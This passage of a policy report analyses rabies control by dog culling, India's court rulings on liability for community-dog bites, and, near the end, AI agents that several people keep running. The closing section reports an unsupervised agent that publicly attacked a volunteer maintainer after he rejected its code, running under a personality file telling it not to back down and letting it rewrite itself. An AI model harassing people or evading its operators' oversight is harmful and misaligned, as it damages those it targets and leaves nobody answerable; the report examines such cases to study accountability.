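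A team could also kill only unvaccinated dogs. If it killed 300 of the 400 unvaccinated dogs, coverage would rise from 60% to 86%, but it would fall back to 60% once 300 unvaccinated newcomers had arrived. The team would also need to recognise vaccinated dogs at a distance.

Field evidence from Bali fits this arithmetic. Arief and colleagues found that subvillages with recent killing had a higher share of young owned dogs and lower vaccination coverage than others. They suggested that owners had replaced their dead dogs with unvaccinated puppies, or that adult dogs were easier to kill.

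### The killing on Flores

Three dogs from Sulawesi brought rabies to the Indonesian island of Flores in September 1997, according to *The rabies epidemic on Flores Island, Indonesia (1998-2003)* (Windiyaningsih, Wilde and colleagues, 2004). The authorities responded with mass killing of dogs, including about 70% of those in the district where the outbreak had begun, in 1998. Rabies spread anyway and was still on the island in June 2004, by which time it had killed at least 113 people.

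Morters, Restif and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence-based control of canine rabies*, put the number of dogs killed across the island over four years at nearly 300,000, about half of the original population.

Very few of these dogs can have been unowned. Wera, Velthuis and colleagues (2013), in *Costs of Rabies Control*, consider it unlikely that Flores had any ownerless dogs. When rabies first appeared in a regency, the authorities could order every dog killed. From 2003, the rules in Manggarai regency allowed people to kill any dog roaming in a public place, even a vaccinated one. Other regencies targeted only unvaccinated roaming dogs, but Wera and colleagues assume that vaccinators put a collar on only one vaccinated dog in ten, so a marksman usually could not tell which dogs were vaccinated. Villagers and owners did most of the killing, often with sticks.

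From 2000 the island combined killing with vaccination. The figures below come from Wera and colleagues. The percentages are shares of registered dogs, and registration missed many dogs, so true vaccination coverage was lower.

| Year | Dogs vaccinated | Dogs killed | Suspect dogs that tested positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 49,632 (23%) | 27,050 | 1,550 of 1,935 |
| 2002 | 79,058 (48%) | 25,297 | 219 of 279 |
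| 2004 | 168,921 (82%) | 9,988 | 13 of 30 |
| 2007 | 78,086 (39%) | 22,603 | 9 of 10 |
| 2009 | 158,086 (61%) | 5,436 | 3 of 7 |
| 2011 | 78,231 (33%) | 106 | 28 of 39 |

Confirmed cases fell by more than 99% between 2000 and 2004, while vaccination more than tripled and killing fell by almost two thirds. Cases rose again after 2009, when killing had almost stopped, but this does not show that killing had kept them down, because vaccination also halved in those years. The figures are also rough, because the laboratory tested few dogs in most years.

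Between 2000 and 2011, people on Flores killed about 164,000 dogs at a cost of $31.70 each, while vaccination cost $2.49 per dog. Nearly all of the $31.70 was the value of the dog to its owner, and other costs, including ammunition, transport and time, came to less than a dollar. Owners, rather than the authorities, therefore bore most of the cost, which may help explain why officials persisted with the killing.

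Flores still had rabies more than 20 years after the first killings. In September 2019 an official in Sikka regency told The Jakarta Post (2019) that emergency teams had vaccinated 23,847 of the regency's roughly 60,000 dogs and still had 11 districts to cover.

### The killing on Bali

Bali had no rabies until 2008. In December of that year, the authorities began killing unconfined dogs in the affected areas with blow darts and strychnine baits, and vaccinating others at fixed posts. The vaccine needed a booster after three months. An estimated 40% of dogs in the two affected regencies received the first injection, and 25% received the booster. By September 2010, rabies had reached 221 villages, or three in ten on the island.

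The government then agreed to suspend the killing so that teams with nets could vaccinate dogs across the whole island. Putra and colleagues give these figures for the three periods, and the monthly killing rates are calculated from their totals.

| | November 2008 to September 2010 | October 2010 to April 2011 | May to December 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs vaccinated | More than 73,000 | 249,429 | 231,155 |
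| Estimated coverage | 40% | Over 70% | Over 70% |
| Dogs killed | 107,900 | 40,500 | 14,000 |
| Dogs killed per month | About 4,900 | About 5,800 | About 1,750 |
| Confirmed rabid dogs per month | 45 | 11 | 6 |
| Newly affected villages per month | 10 | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| Dog bites treated per month | 6,256 | 4,589 | 4,197 |
| Human deaths from rabies | 94 | 34 | 9 |

If these figures are right, the killing did not slow during the first vaccination campaign, despite the official suspension. Rabies declined only when vaccination coverage was high, while killing continued at a similar rate, which suggests that vaccination made the difference. The killing figures are uncertain, because elsewhere in the same paper Putra and colleagues give a total of 40,000 dogs killed during the two campaigns, not 54,500. There was also no comparison area, and part of the decline in rabies could be the natural end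 of an epidemic wave.

The killing may also have helped spread the virus. Owners moved dogs to keep them from the killing teams, and some of those dogs could have been infected. Morters and colleagues describe how a team killed dogs throughout Kelusa, a village that had never had rabies. Within days, two residents had replaced vaccinated adult dogs with unvaccinated puppies from elsewhere.

Vaccination did not eliminate rabies on Bali. *Evaluation of Community-Based Dog Welfare and Rabies Project in Sanur* reports that laboratories there confirmed the disease in 93 dogs in 2017, and that two people died of it. The government recorded 476,459 dog vaccinations in 2018.

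Many people support action against "strays" because they misjudge whose dogs they see. *Public attitudes, perceptions, and suggested strategies for managing free-roaming dogs* (Tayebwa, Ssekandi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,307 people in Uganda, where some authorities poison dogs with strychnine. People in towns most often believed that roaming dogs were feral, while half of those in the countryside thought the dogs had escaped from their owners. Poisoning was among the measures respondents proposed most often, yet 76% expressed sympathy for the dogs.

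### Whether rabies spreads more slowly where dogs are fewer

The argument for killing dogs to control rabies depends on a rabid dog biting fewer others when there are fewer dogs around. If bites are proportional to the number of dogs per square kilometre (density-dependent transmission), halving the population halves R0, for example from 1.2 to 0.6, and the outbreak dies out. If a rabid dog bites about the same number of others however many live nearby (frequency-dependent transmission), halving the population leaves R0 at 1.2. Vaccinating half the dogs cuts the effective reproduction number to 0.6 in both cases.

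Morters and colleagues reviewed the evidence for each view. The two Tanzanian districts with similar R0 values both had few dogs, but R0 also varies little over a much wider range of densities. It was below 2 in a Mexican city with 110 dogs per square kilometre, and about 1.2 in Bali, almost the same as in populations a tenth as dense. If density mattered much, these values should differ far more.

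However, if transmission were purely frequency-dependent, nothing would slow the epidemic as dogs died, and in a simple model rabies would wipe out the whole population. But rabies usually infects fewer than 0.5% of dogs a month. Morters and colleagues suggest that incidence stays this low because people quickly kill rabid dogs and any dogs bitten by them. In crowded places someone notices a rabid dog sooner, so it has less time to bite. This could hide a real effect of density, so the review does not rule one out.

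The failure on Flores is hard to explain even if density does matter. With an R0 below 2, killing half the dogs should have ended the epidemic. Morters and colleagues think that people may have offset the killing by moving dogs, some of them infected. Owners may also have taken better care of their remaining dogs.

The review reports the same sequence in Korea and Israel, where killing failed to control dog rabies and vaccination later succeeded. Because killing always came first, it could have made the later vaccination easier by leaving fewer dogs to catch. Researchers in Ontario killed raccoons for this reason before vaccinating the rest. But this only works if the population stays low until the vaccinators arrive, and owners who want a guard dog will not usually wait that long to replace one.

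*The effects of geographical distributions of buildings and roads* modelled the chance that one imported rabid dog would infect at least one local dog in two places in southern Thailand, Tepha and the larger Hatyai. In the model, removing 20% of the dogs reduced that chance by only 7% to 8%. Removing 80% reduced it by 74% in Tepha but only 50% in Hatyai, where it would have meant removing about 166,000 dogs.

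### Where removal has worked

The United Kingdom eliminated dog rabies by 1922 without vaccinating dogs. Wera and colleagues list the measures as shooting strays, muzzling all pet dogs and quarantining imported ones. *Rabies elimination research* also credits muzzling, limits on movement and the removal of unowned dogs with helping to control rabies in the UK and the United States. It distinguishes these targeted measures from indiscriminate killing.

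Muzzling probably prevented much of the spread of rabies, because a muzzled dog cannot bite. It also made removal more accurate, because if owners obeyed the rule, an unmuzzled dog in the street probably had no owner, or at least no careful one. The sea and the quarantine rules kept infected dogs from arriving, which neither Flores nor Bali managed. Shooting strays was therefore one part of a system that already controlled most owned dogs.

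Tayebwa and colleagues write that rich countries have steadily reduced their stray populations by catching, sterilising and rehoming dogs. They consider this impractical in poorer countries because it is expensive and authorities do not enforce the rules. The method works only if shelters have enough money to take in dogs every year and enough households want to adopt them.

The United States also shows how important it is to limit the supply of new dogs. According to an undated report by ACC&D, a non-profit that promotes non-surgical sterilisation, US shelters were killing 3.5 to 4.5 million dogs and cats a year. This was about 80% fewer than in the 1970s, which implies roughly 17 to 23 million a year then. People often credit the fall to the sterilisation of pets, which was rare before 1970 and had reached about 75% of owned dogs by the time of the report. The figures do not show how many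 dogs were on the streets or how much of the fall was due to sterilisation, but they suggest that killing on a huge scale did not by itself stop unwanted animals from arriving at shelters.

In these examples, the authorities could get most owners to muzzle, confine or sterilise their dogs, so catchers had fewer dogs to deal with and fewer new dogs replaced the ones they removed. On Flores and Bali, most of the roaming dogs belonged to people who wanted them back.

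### Turkey's law of 2024

Turkey is attempting removal on a far larger scale. A 2004 law required municipalities to sterilise and vaccinate street dogs and return them to where they had caught them. Parliament amended the law on 30 July 2024, and municipalities must now take dogs off the streets and keep them in shelters until someone adopts them. Vets may put down dogs that are dangerous or incurably ill. In May 2025 the Constitutional Court rejected the main opposition party's request to annul the changes.

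When parliament debated the law, the government estimated that Turkey had about four million free-roaming dogs. The country's shelters had room for about 105,000, or fewer than 3%. Even a tenfold increase in places would house only about a quarter of the dogs. Municipalities have until the end of 2028 to build the shelters, so a shortage of places before then would not prove that the law had failed.

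Catching and sheltering the dogs would depend heavily on adoption. If municipalities caught one million dogs a year and found homes for half of them, the other 500,000 a year would fill a system with ten times the 2024 shelter capacity in about two years. After that, municipalities could take in more dogs only as others died or were adopted. Otherwise, they would have to kill dogs to make room or leave them on the street. Abandoned pets would add to the number they had to catch.

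## Who answers when a community dog bites

A town that cannot shelter all its street dogs, as may happen in Turkey, has to settle who pays when one bites somebody. When an owned dog bites, the victim usually claims against the owner, and in many countries the owner must pay even if they took reasonable care, a rule called strict liability. The owner chose to keep the dog, could have confined it, and is usually the easiest person to find.

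A community dog has caregivers rather than an owner. They may be just as easy to find as an owner, but none of them has agreed to keep the dog, and none can shut it in at night without turning it into a pet. If a dog that five households feed bites a child, the parents might sue one household, all five, the residents' association or the municipality, and might lose whichever they choose. Indian law recognizes community dogs, and the country's courts have spent much of 2025 and 2026 considering who is responsible for them.

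### The Animal Birth Control Rules

The Government of India's *Animal Birth Control Rules, 2023* (2023) replaced rules dating from 2001. They define a community animal as one "born in a Community for which no ownership has been claimed" by any person or organisation, and they exclude wild animals. The definition does not require a caregiver, so it covers dogs that nobody feeds as well as those with regular feeders.

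Rule 7 divides dogs into two classes. Pet animals are dogs that individuals own and keep indoors. The other class covers street dogs, "community owned Indian dogs" and abandoned pedigree dogs, if they are homeless and live on the street or in a gated campus. The wording is loose, because the rule describes dogs as community owned, while an animal counts as a community animal only if nobody has claimed ownership of it. A guard dog whose owner lets it out every morning fits neither class, because it is neither kept indoors nor homeless.

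Owners must have their pets vaccinated and sterilised. The local authority must do the same for street dogs, and may hire an animal welfare organisation to do the work. The team must keep each dog in a kennel for at least four days after surgery. Rule 11(19) then requires the team to release the dog "at the same place or locality" where they caught it, and to record the date, time and place.

Under rule 20, feeding is instead the job of the residents' welfare association, the apartment owners' association or a representative of the local authority, which must arrange it for the community animals in its area together with residents who already feed them or want to. They must agree on feeding spots away from play areas, entrances and staircases, and on times when few children and older people are about. If they cannot agree, the decision goes to a seven-member committee that includes vets,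 the police, animal welfare bodies, the association and whoever complained. People can therefore feed a dog for years under an official arrangement without anyone claiming it.

The duties in rule 16 do not include compensating the victim. Whoever runs the sterilisation programme must record a complaint about a bite, inform a government hospital, catch the dog and observe it. A dog that probably has rabies stays in isolation until it dies. A dog that is merely "furious in nature" goes to an animal welfare organisation, which treats it and releases it after ten days. The victim is advised to get treatment and is listed in a register.

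The Rules extend "owner" to anyone with possession or custody of an animal. That probably includes a charity with a dog in its kennels, but probably not a neighbour who puts out rice every evening.

### Four orders in nine months

In 2025 India's Supreme Court opened a case on its own initiative and named it after a headline, "City Hounded by Strays, Kids Pay Price". A lawyer appointed to advise the Court said reported dog bites in India had risen from 2.2 million in 2022 to 3.7 million in 2024.

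In the first order, *In Re* (2025) of 11 August, two judges of the Supreme Court of India told the authorities in Delhi and four neighbouring cities to pick up stray dogs from every locality and release none of them. The authorities had eight weeks to report on new shelters, starting with places for about 5,000 dogs. The judges threatened the "strictest of actions" against anyone who obstructed the work.

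That order contradicted rule 11(19), and it lasted eleven days. On 22 August three judges suspended the ban on release. Under the Supreme Court of India's second *In Re* order (2025), teams would sterilise, deworm and vaccinate the dogs and return them to the same area, keeping back only those that had known or suspected rabies or behaved aggressively. The Court later explained that the authorities might have been unable to carry out the first order.

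The August compromise also required municipalities to set aside feeding areas in every ward, and anyone who fed dogs elsewhere on the street became liable to legal action. People who wanted to adopt a street dog could apply to the municipality, and then had to make sure the dog did not return to the street. Adoption was thus the only way a community dog could get a named person who answered for it. The judges also extended the case from the Delhi region to the whole country.

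In a third order, *In Re* of 7 November, the Supreme Court of India made an exception to the return rule. Municipal bodies had to remove every stray from schools, colleges, hospitals, sports complexes, bus stations and railway stations, sterilise and vaccinate it, and keep it in a shelter. The judges reasoned that returning the dogs to those places would defeat the purpose of removing them. Each institution had to secure its premises and name an officer responsible for keeping dogs out. The judges relied on press reports of bites, including one about a pupil in Kerala who was bitten in a classroom at a school where a dog had given birth in an unused corner of the building.

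Animal welfare groups asked the Court to change or withdraw this order. They argued that it broke rule 11(19), that unsterilised dogs would move into the areas where dogs had been removed, and that nobody could afford it. Their lawyers assumed ten dogs at each of India's 1,546,941 educational institutions, and calculated that more than 15 million dogs would need 77,000 shelters and over 220 billion rupees' worth of food a year. Ten is a guess, but even one dog per institution would require 1.5 million shelter places.

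On 19 May 2026, the Supreme Court of India dismissed all these applications in *In Re* (2026 INSC 506). The judges thought the costs were overstated, because authorities could adapt existing cattle pounds, cow shelters and animal shelters. They did not say how many dogs these could hold. They also approved guidelines from the Animal Welfare Board of India, a government body, that extended the November order to parks, religious sites, airports and tourist sites. This extension can only increase the number of shelter places needed.

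The judgment also allows authorities to put down rabid, incurably ill or demonstrably dangerous dogs if they follow the 2023 Rules. But rule 15 allows euthanasia only for incurably ill and mortally wounded dogs, and rule 16 requires rabid dogs to be isolated until they die. A municipal vet who wants to put down a healthy but aggressive dog therefore has the Court's general permission, but no rule provides for it.

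### A class that gives no right to stay

The main legal dispute was whether a dog that lives at a school counts as one of the "street dogs" or "community owned" dogs in rule 7. If it does, rule 11(19) seems to require the team to return it to the school.

In paragraphs 39 to 49, the Court held that rule 7 describes dogs so that authorities know which ones to manage, and that a description cannot give a dog a right to live anywhere. The Rules take their force from the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals Act of 1960, which defines a street as a road, lane, passage or open space "to which the public have access". The judges concluded that "same place or locality" in rule 11(19) means streets and similar open places. Schools and hospitals control who enters, so dogs caught there fall outside both the duty of return and the class described in rule 7.

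The Court's point about rule 7 is convincing, because a list of the dogs that a municipality must sterilise does not guarantee any of them a home. But the welfare groups relied mainly on rule 11(19), which is phrased as a command, and the Court's reading of that rule is more strained. Rule 11(19) does not contain the word "street", and rule 7 expressly covers dogs living "within a gated campus". The judges replied that the Rules cannot have been meant to cover schools and hospitals, but did not say which gated campuses the phrase does cover.

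The definition of a street also fits some of the listed places badly. The public walks in and out of a bus station all day, so it looks more like an open space with public access than like a school. For such places, the decision depends more on the judges' concern for safety and on Article 142 of the Constitution, which lets the Supreme Court make any order needed to do "complete justice" in a case.

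Caregivers therefore cannot use their years of feeding a dog on a campus as grounds to insist on its return there. On ordinary streets, rule 11(19) still applies, so the dogs go back.

### Feeding by affidavit

In paragraphs 71 to 74, the judges asked whether those who defend the presence of street dogs would accept liability in tort, meaning that victims could sue them for damages. They noted that India had no clear framework for fixing such liability, and created one for educational institutions. Any welfare group or student body that feeds or looks after dogs on a campus must now file an affidavit, a sworn written statement, with the head of the institution, accepting liability for injuries. Without the affidavit the group may not feed the dogs, and a head who does not enforce this also faces action.

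The judges treated NALSAR University of Law in Hyderabad separately. Its Animal Law Centre had presented the campus as a model of humane treatment for other institutions, and the judges allowed the Centre to run CNVR there as an experiment. In exchange, the Centre must give the vice-chancellor an undertaking that it will be liable for any stray-dog bite on the campus.

As worded, the undertaking covers a bite by a dog that wandered in that morning and that nobody at the Centre has seen, so the Centre is in effect responsible for a place rather than for particular dogs. That may be reasonable for an organisation that runs the whole programme, because a victim would not have to prove which dog bit them or who had been feeding it.

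The rule for other campus groups is harder to apply. The same judgment upholds the removal of every stray from campuses, so it is unclear which dogs a group with an affidavit would be feeding. Perhaps groups may feed dogs until the catchers come, or an affidavit is a first step towards an exception like NALSAR's. The judges also did not require insurance. A student society may have little money, and its members graduate, so its affidavit gives a bite victim somebody to sue but not necessarily any compensation.

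Off campus, nobody has to sign anything, so a resident who feeds dogs at an agreed spot under rule 20 has not accepted any liability. A resident who feeds them in the wrong place faces action for the feeding, whether or not a dog bites anyone.

The judges were stricter with the authorities in principle. They held that the constitutional right to life obliges States to protect people from dog attacks, and that a lack of money is no defence. Officials who keep ignoring the Court's orders may face contempt proceedings, disciplinary action and claims in tort. But the judgment sets up no fund or scale of payments for victims. The High Court for Punjab, Haryana and Chandigarh had gone further in 2023, making the State primarily responsible for paying victims at least 10,000 rupees for each tooth mark and allowing the State to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

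### Weak programmes and slow compliance

The Court attributed the number of dogs "to a considerable extent" to the failure of States and municipalities to carry out the sterilisation rules. The States' affidavits described too few sterilisation centres, many of them short of vets, trained staff and equipment, and some running far below capacity. India has had sterilisation rules since 2001, and the judges wrote that the problem would not have reached its present size if the States had built up capacity from the start. The finding fits results from Indian cities, where dog numbers fell only when teams kept sterilisation rates high for several years.

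The judges also cited a news report from Madhya Pradesh about an organisation accused of keeping 795 dog reproductive organs so that it could bill for operations more than once. Rule 17 is meant to prevent this by requiring inspectors to count the organs, check the total against the operations reported, and have the organs destroyed at once.

The bite figures the judges quoted are alarming but hard to interpret. Tamil Nadu recorded about 263,000 bites in the first four months of 2026, a yearly rate about 26% higher than the 625,000 recorded in 2025. Karnataka's total rose from about 230,000 in 2023 to nearly 500,000 in 2025. These numbers came from newspapers, and some of them include bites by pets. They do not show how many victims were bitten by community dogs, or how much of the increase comes from better reporting.

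The Court ordered every district to have at least one working sterilisation centre. It then handed supervision to the High Courts, which were to report every four months, with the first reports due on 17 November 2026.

On 21 July the Madras High Court complained that Tamil Nadu had taken no concrete steps (Sajeev, 2026, *Madras High Court Expresses Displeasure On Lack Of Steps*). Two days later the Delhi High Court opened its own case (Thapliyal, 2026, *'Common Man Is Really Troubled'*). At that hearing the bench remarked on the many dogs wearing collars on the court's own premises (*Delhi HC Monitors Stray Dog Rules*, 2026). A collar suggests that somebody looks after a dog, but it does not identify anyone who would answer for it. By October the Delhi court thought the public was suffering because officials were apparently not applying the directions strictly (Thapliyal, 2026, *Public Suffering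 Due To Authorities' Failure To Implement SC Directions*).

Elsewhere, judges were still trying to obtain basic information. The Bombay High Court warned local officials in Goa that they might face contempt proceedings for failing to supply data on stray dogs and cattle (Vaishya, 2026, *Bombay High Court Threatens Contempt Action Against Goa Civic Officials*). Kerala's High Court asked for monthly reports (Jennath, 2026, *Kerala High Court Calls For Monthly Compliance Report From Local Bodies*) and wanted each local body graded as complying fully, partly or not at all (Thomas, *Stray dogs*). In late November, the High Court for Punjab and Haryana ordered the authorities to publish monthly sterilisation figures on a website (Hindustan Times, 2026, *HC orders monthly sterilisation reports from Punjab, Haryana, Chandigarh*).

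The Supreme Court had given the States until 7 August to file affidavits on their progress. Jharkhand submitted its affidavit to its High Court on 25 August, 18 days late. The court's summary, in *Unknown vs The State Of Jharkhand And Others* (2026), begins with instructions from the State's most senior civil servant and the appointment of a State-level officer, both much easier than sterilising dogs.

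### Italy's answer: the public body

Article 2052 of Italy's Civil Code makes an animal's owner, or whoever is using it, liable for the harm it does unless they prove that an unforeseeable event caused the harm. A street dog has no owner or user. Italy's framework law on pets and strays, Law 281 of 1991, makes public bodies responsible for controlling strays, and regional laws divide the work between municipalities and local health authorities. To decide who is liable for a bite, Italian courts therefore ask which body the region has put in charge of catching strays.

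Italian courts have generally not applied the strict rule of Article 2052 to that body. The victim has to prove fault under Article 2043, the general rule on wrongful harm, for example by showing that residents had reported the dog and nobody came. A public body can pay, unlike many caregivers, and it has vans and kennels it can use to prevent further bites. Caregivers have little reason to fear a lawsuit. But a victim may get nothing if nobody had noticed the dog before the bite. Because the responsible body varies by region, a victim may also sue the wrong one.

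### The American answer: whoever keeps or harbours the dog

In the United States each state makes its own law on dog bites, and many define an owner broadly. Illinois's Animal Control Act defines an owner to include anyone who keeps or harbours an animal, has it in their care, acts as its custodian, or knowingly lets a dog remain on premises they occupy. Any of these people is liable if the dog attacks someone without provocation. Minnesota's statute also treats people who harbour or keep a dog as owners, but it makes the actual owner primarily liable. Some local ordinances go further and treat a person who has fed an animal for a set number of days as its owner.

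Under most state laws, giving a dog a few meals does not make someone its owner. In *Steinberg v. Petta* (1986), the Supreme Court of Illinois held that keeping or harbouring an animal involves some measure of care, custody or control, and that a landlord who only allowed a tenant to have a dog did not meet that test. A person who feeds a dog on the pavement is therefore probably not its owner, but one who lets it sleep on the porch every night may well be.

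The table applies these rules to the dog that five households feed. The dog bites the child in a public street in every row except the campus one.

| Place | The parents' most promising claim | What they would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| India, most States | Against the local authority | That it neglected its duties towards street dogs |
| Punjab, Haryana and Chandigarh | Against the State, under the 2023 ruling | The bite and the number of tooth marks |
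| India, on a campus where a group has filed an affidavit | Against the group | The bite, and probably a link to the dogs the group looks after |
| Italy | Against the body in charge of strays in that region | Fault, such as an ignored report |
| Illinois | Against a household that sheltered the dog or let it stay on its premises | That the household kept or harboured it, and that nobody provoked it |

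The Illinois approach suits a place where most dogs have owners and animal control removes the rest. Someone who shelters a stray there has taken a dog out of that system and can reasonably be asked to register it or hand it over. Indian law, by contrast, requires that street dogs be returned to the street after they are caught.

### Should whoever sustains a dog answer for it?

The wider American definitions and the Indian affidavit both rest on the idea that a person who sustains a dog should bear the consequences. This argument has three premises: feeding gives a person control over the dog, feeding helps to cause the bite, and making feeders pay would do more good than harm.

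Feeding a dog gives a person some control over it, but not much over whether it bites. A regular feeder can decide where and when the dog eats, and can often hold it still for a vaccinator, but the dog stays out after the feeder goes home. Most of the Thai caregivers in the 2011 telephone survey did not think they were the main person looking after the dog. Feeders could reliably prevent bites only by confining the dog, and almost any law would then treat them as its owner.

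Supporters of liability can reply that limited control still creates a limited duty. Someone who puts down food beside a school gate as the children come out creates a danger they could easily avoid. A court could hold that person liable for careless feeding without making them answer for everything the dog does. Rule 20 already sets a standard of care by requiring feeding in safe places at quiet times. This reply seems right, but it supports a much narrower liability than an owner's.

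Making control the test also puts the greatest legal risk on the most useful caregivers. Someone who takes a dog to the vet, buys it a collar and lets it sleep on the porch looks far more like an owner than someone who only throws it scraps. A cautious lawyer would advise the more involved caregiver to do less.

The premise that feeding leads to more bites is weaker still, because the evidence for it is thin. The Supreme Court's account has varied. In August 2025 it justified its limits on feeding by citing reports of incidents caused by unregulated feeding. In November it listed the underlying causes as poor sterilisation programmes, food waste around institutions, unsecured premises and a lack of public awareness, and did not include feeding by caregivers.

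Even if food matters, it is hard to assign one bite to one feeder. Suppose a dog gets half its food from rubbish and a tenth from each of five households. If any one household stopped, the dog would still have nine tenths of its food and would probably stay where it was, even though the five together supply half of what it eats. Courts can make each contributor in such cases liable for the whole sum. The parents would then sue whichever household they could identify, most likely the one that cares for the dog openly.

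The same reasoning applies to parties nobody would call caregivers. In this example, the dog gets as much food from uncollected rubbish as from all five households together. If whoever sustains a dog is liable for its bites, the municipality that leaves the rubbish in the street owes half the damages. Excusing the municipality because it does not feed the dog on purpose, as the households do, would make liability depend on intention rather than on who sustains the dog. A municipality that knows dogs live on its rubbish can also hardly claim ignorance.

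Opponents of liability also predict that it would drive caregivers away, leaving dogs hungrier, warier of people and harder to vaccinate. Nobody seems to have measured this, but it is plausible. The welfare groups' lawyers put the cost of feeding a dog at 40 rupees a day, or 14,600 rupees a year. At the minimum rate in Punjab and Haryana, a bite that leaves four tooth marks costs 40,000 rupees, almost three years of food for one dog. Many students would stop feeding dogs if they faced that bill alone.

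The effect would be smaller if many people shared the risk. Suppose a campus group looks after 30 dogs that cause three such bites a year. The bites would cost 120,000 rupees, adding about 27% to the yearly food bill of 438,000 rupees. A university could pay that, or insure against it. The effect of liability on caregivers may therefore depend mostly on whether a fund or an individual has to pay. The Supreme Court left each group to decide that.

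Supporters of liability may also welcome the loss of some caregivers. Few of the dogs in the Thai survey were known to be sterilised, so many of the people feeding them were doing little to limit their number. But liability would not necessarily drive those people away first. Organised groups that sterilise dogs would be the easiest to sue because they have names, addresses and bank accounts, while someone who leaves out leftovers after dark could carry on as before.

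The Supreme Court argued mainly that people who claim a right to keep dogs in a place should accept responsibility for what happens there, which is a better argument than the one about sustenance. A group that persuades a university to let dogs stay has made a choice on behalf of everyone who uses the campus. NALSAR's Animal Law Centre fits this description because it asked for permission and will run the programme that returns the dogs, whereas a student who gives a dog a biscuit does not.

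A resident who feeds a dog in the street is not responsible for its being there, because the municipality put it there under rule 11(19). By the Court's own principle, the municipality should answer for that dog, as the Italian body in charge of strays does. It already has a duty to sterilise and vaccinate the dog. Taxpayers who never wanted street dogs would then share the cost of the bites. But a municipality can reduce bites by vaccinating, sterilising and collecting rubbish, and having to compensate every victim would give it a financial reason to do so. A poor municipality, however, might neither prevent bites nor compensate the victims.

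## AI agents kept running by many people

Some software is beginning to pose the same problem as a dog that many people feed and nobody owns. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions over time, such as sending messages, running code or spending money. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can keep working for hours or months. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and can change or stop it. A provider is a company that supplies the model or the computing.

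An agent needs five things to keep running:

- a model, which works out what to do next
- computing, meaning a machine on which the agent's program runs
- money to pay for the model and the machine
- accounts through which it can act, such as an email address or a social media profile
- instructions, which set its goals and limits

United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes how the parts of OpenClaw, an agent program by the developer Peter Steinberger, fit together. The user picks a model, which may run on a provider's computers or on the user's own. The agent's memory is stored in plain text files on the user's disk. Every 30 minutes by default, the agent goes through a checklist and either sends the user a message or confirms that all is well. It does this even when the user is away, so it can keep working long after the user has stopped paying attention.

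### Who pays, who can stop it and who answers

The three questions about control over a dog also apply to an AI agent. Feeding an agent means paying for it or hosting it. Confining it means being able to limit what it does or stop it. Claiming it means being named as the person who answers for it. This comparison is this report's own, as is the term "semi-owned AI agent", which means an agent that several people keep running but none of them accepts responsibility for.

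| Position of the agent | Who pays for it or hosts it | Who can stop it | Who is named as answerable | Nearest kind of dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched by its operator | The operator | The operator, at once | The operator | Owned and confined |
| Left running | The operator | The operator, once they notice | The operator, if anyone can find them | Owned and roaming |
| Sustained by several people (semi-owned) | Several people | Whoever controls its program, machine or accounts | Nobody | Community dog |
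| Claimed by nobody | Its own funds, or anyone who adds to them | Possibly a provider or a platform | Nobody | Unowned dog |

People who supply an agent are more often able to control it than people who feed a dog. If one household stops feeding a street dog, the dog finds food elsewhere, but if a company switches off an agent's only server, the agent stops. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary case, in which a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment. The sponsor can end the agent by shutting down the program or cancelling its passwords. Someone who only gives money has much less control, because the agent can keep spending the gift after the giver loses interest.

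### Agents that their operators watch

Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes Samantha, an OpenClaw agent used by a friend of the writer. Samantha breaks a goal into steps, carries them out, and alerts its user when it needs a password or payment details. The friend planned to give it a preloaded credit card with a $100 limit. If it ordered the wrong thing, the shop would know whose card was used, and the loss could not exceed $100.

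Some operators keep a closer watch on their agents. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks its user to approve each action unless the user changes the setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of those who had stopped approving each step were probably still watching.

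Many agents have somebody watching them. A second Anthropic study analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of all agents that somebody watches is harder to estimate. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% seemed impossible to undo.

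The other 27% is a share of actions, so it does not show what share of agents are unwatched. Busy agents count more heavily in a sample of actions. If nine watched agents take ten actions each and one unwatched agent takes 90, half of the actions are unwatched but only a tenth of the agents are. Anthropic's own model did the sorting from individual actions, without a view of whole agents, so it may have missed people who checked the work afterwards. The figures come from a single provider and from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have changed quickly since.

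### The agent "crabby-rathbun"

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked a volunteer programmer, and for several days nobody knew who was running it. The agent used an account named crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and propose changes to each other's projects. The account proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, in response to a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026).

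Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, had written that task for beginners. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that describing the problem took him longer than fixing it would have. He did it so that newcomers could learn by doing something useful, and he thought the effort was wasted on an agent. The project also required a human to be involved in every new contribution, to spare its volunteers work. He closed the proposal.

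The agent then published a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", which accused Shambaugh of insecurity and of guarding his territory, and linked to it from the GitHub discussion. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. The maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worth having, regardless of who had written it.

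When Shambaugh wrote his follow-up a few days later, the agent was still active and nobody had claimed it. He could not tell whether a person had told it to attack him. The operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

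The agent ran on OpenClaw, on a separate virtual machine, with its own accounts. The operator had told it to look for projects, write code and submit it on a schedule, and reported giving it "very little guidance" from day to day. Most of the operator's messages were short questions, such as what code the agent had fixed. The agent's personality file contained instructions to have strong opinions and not back down, and gave the agent permission to rewrite the file.

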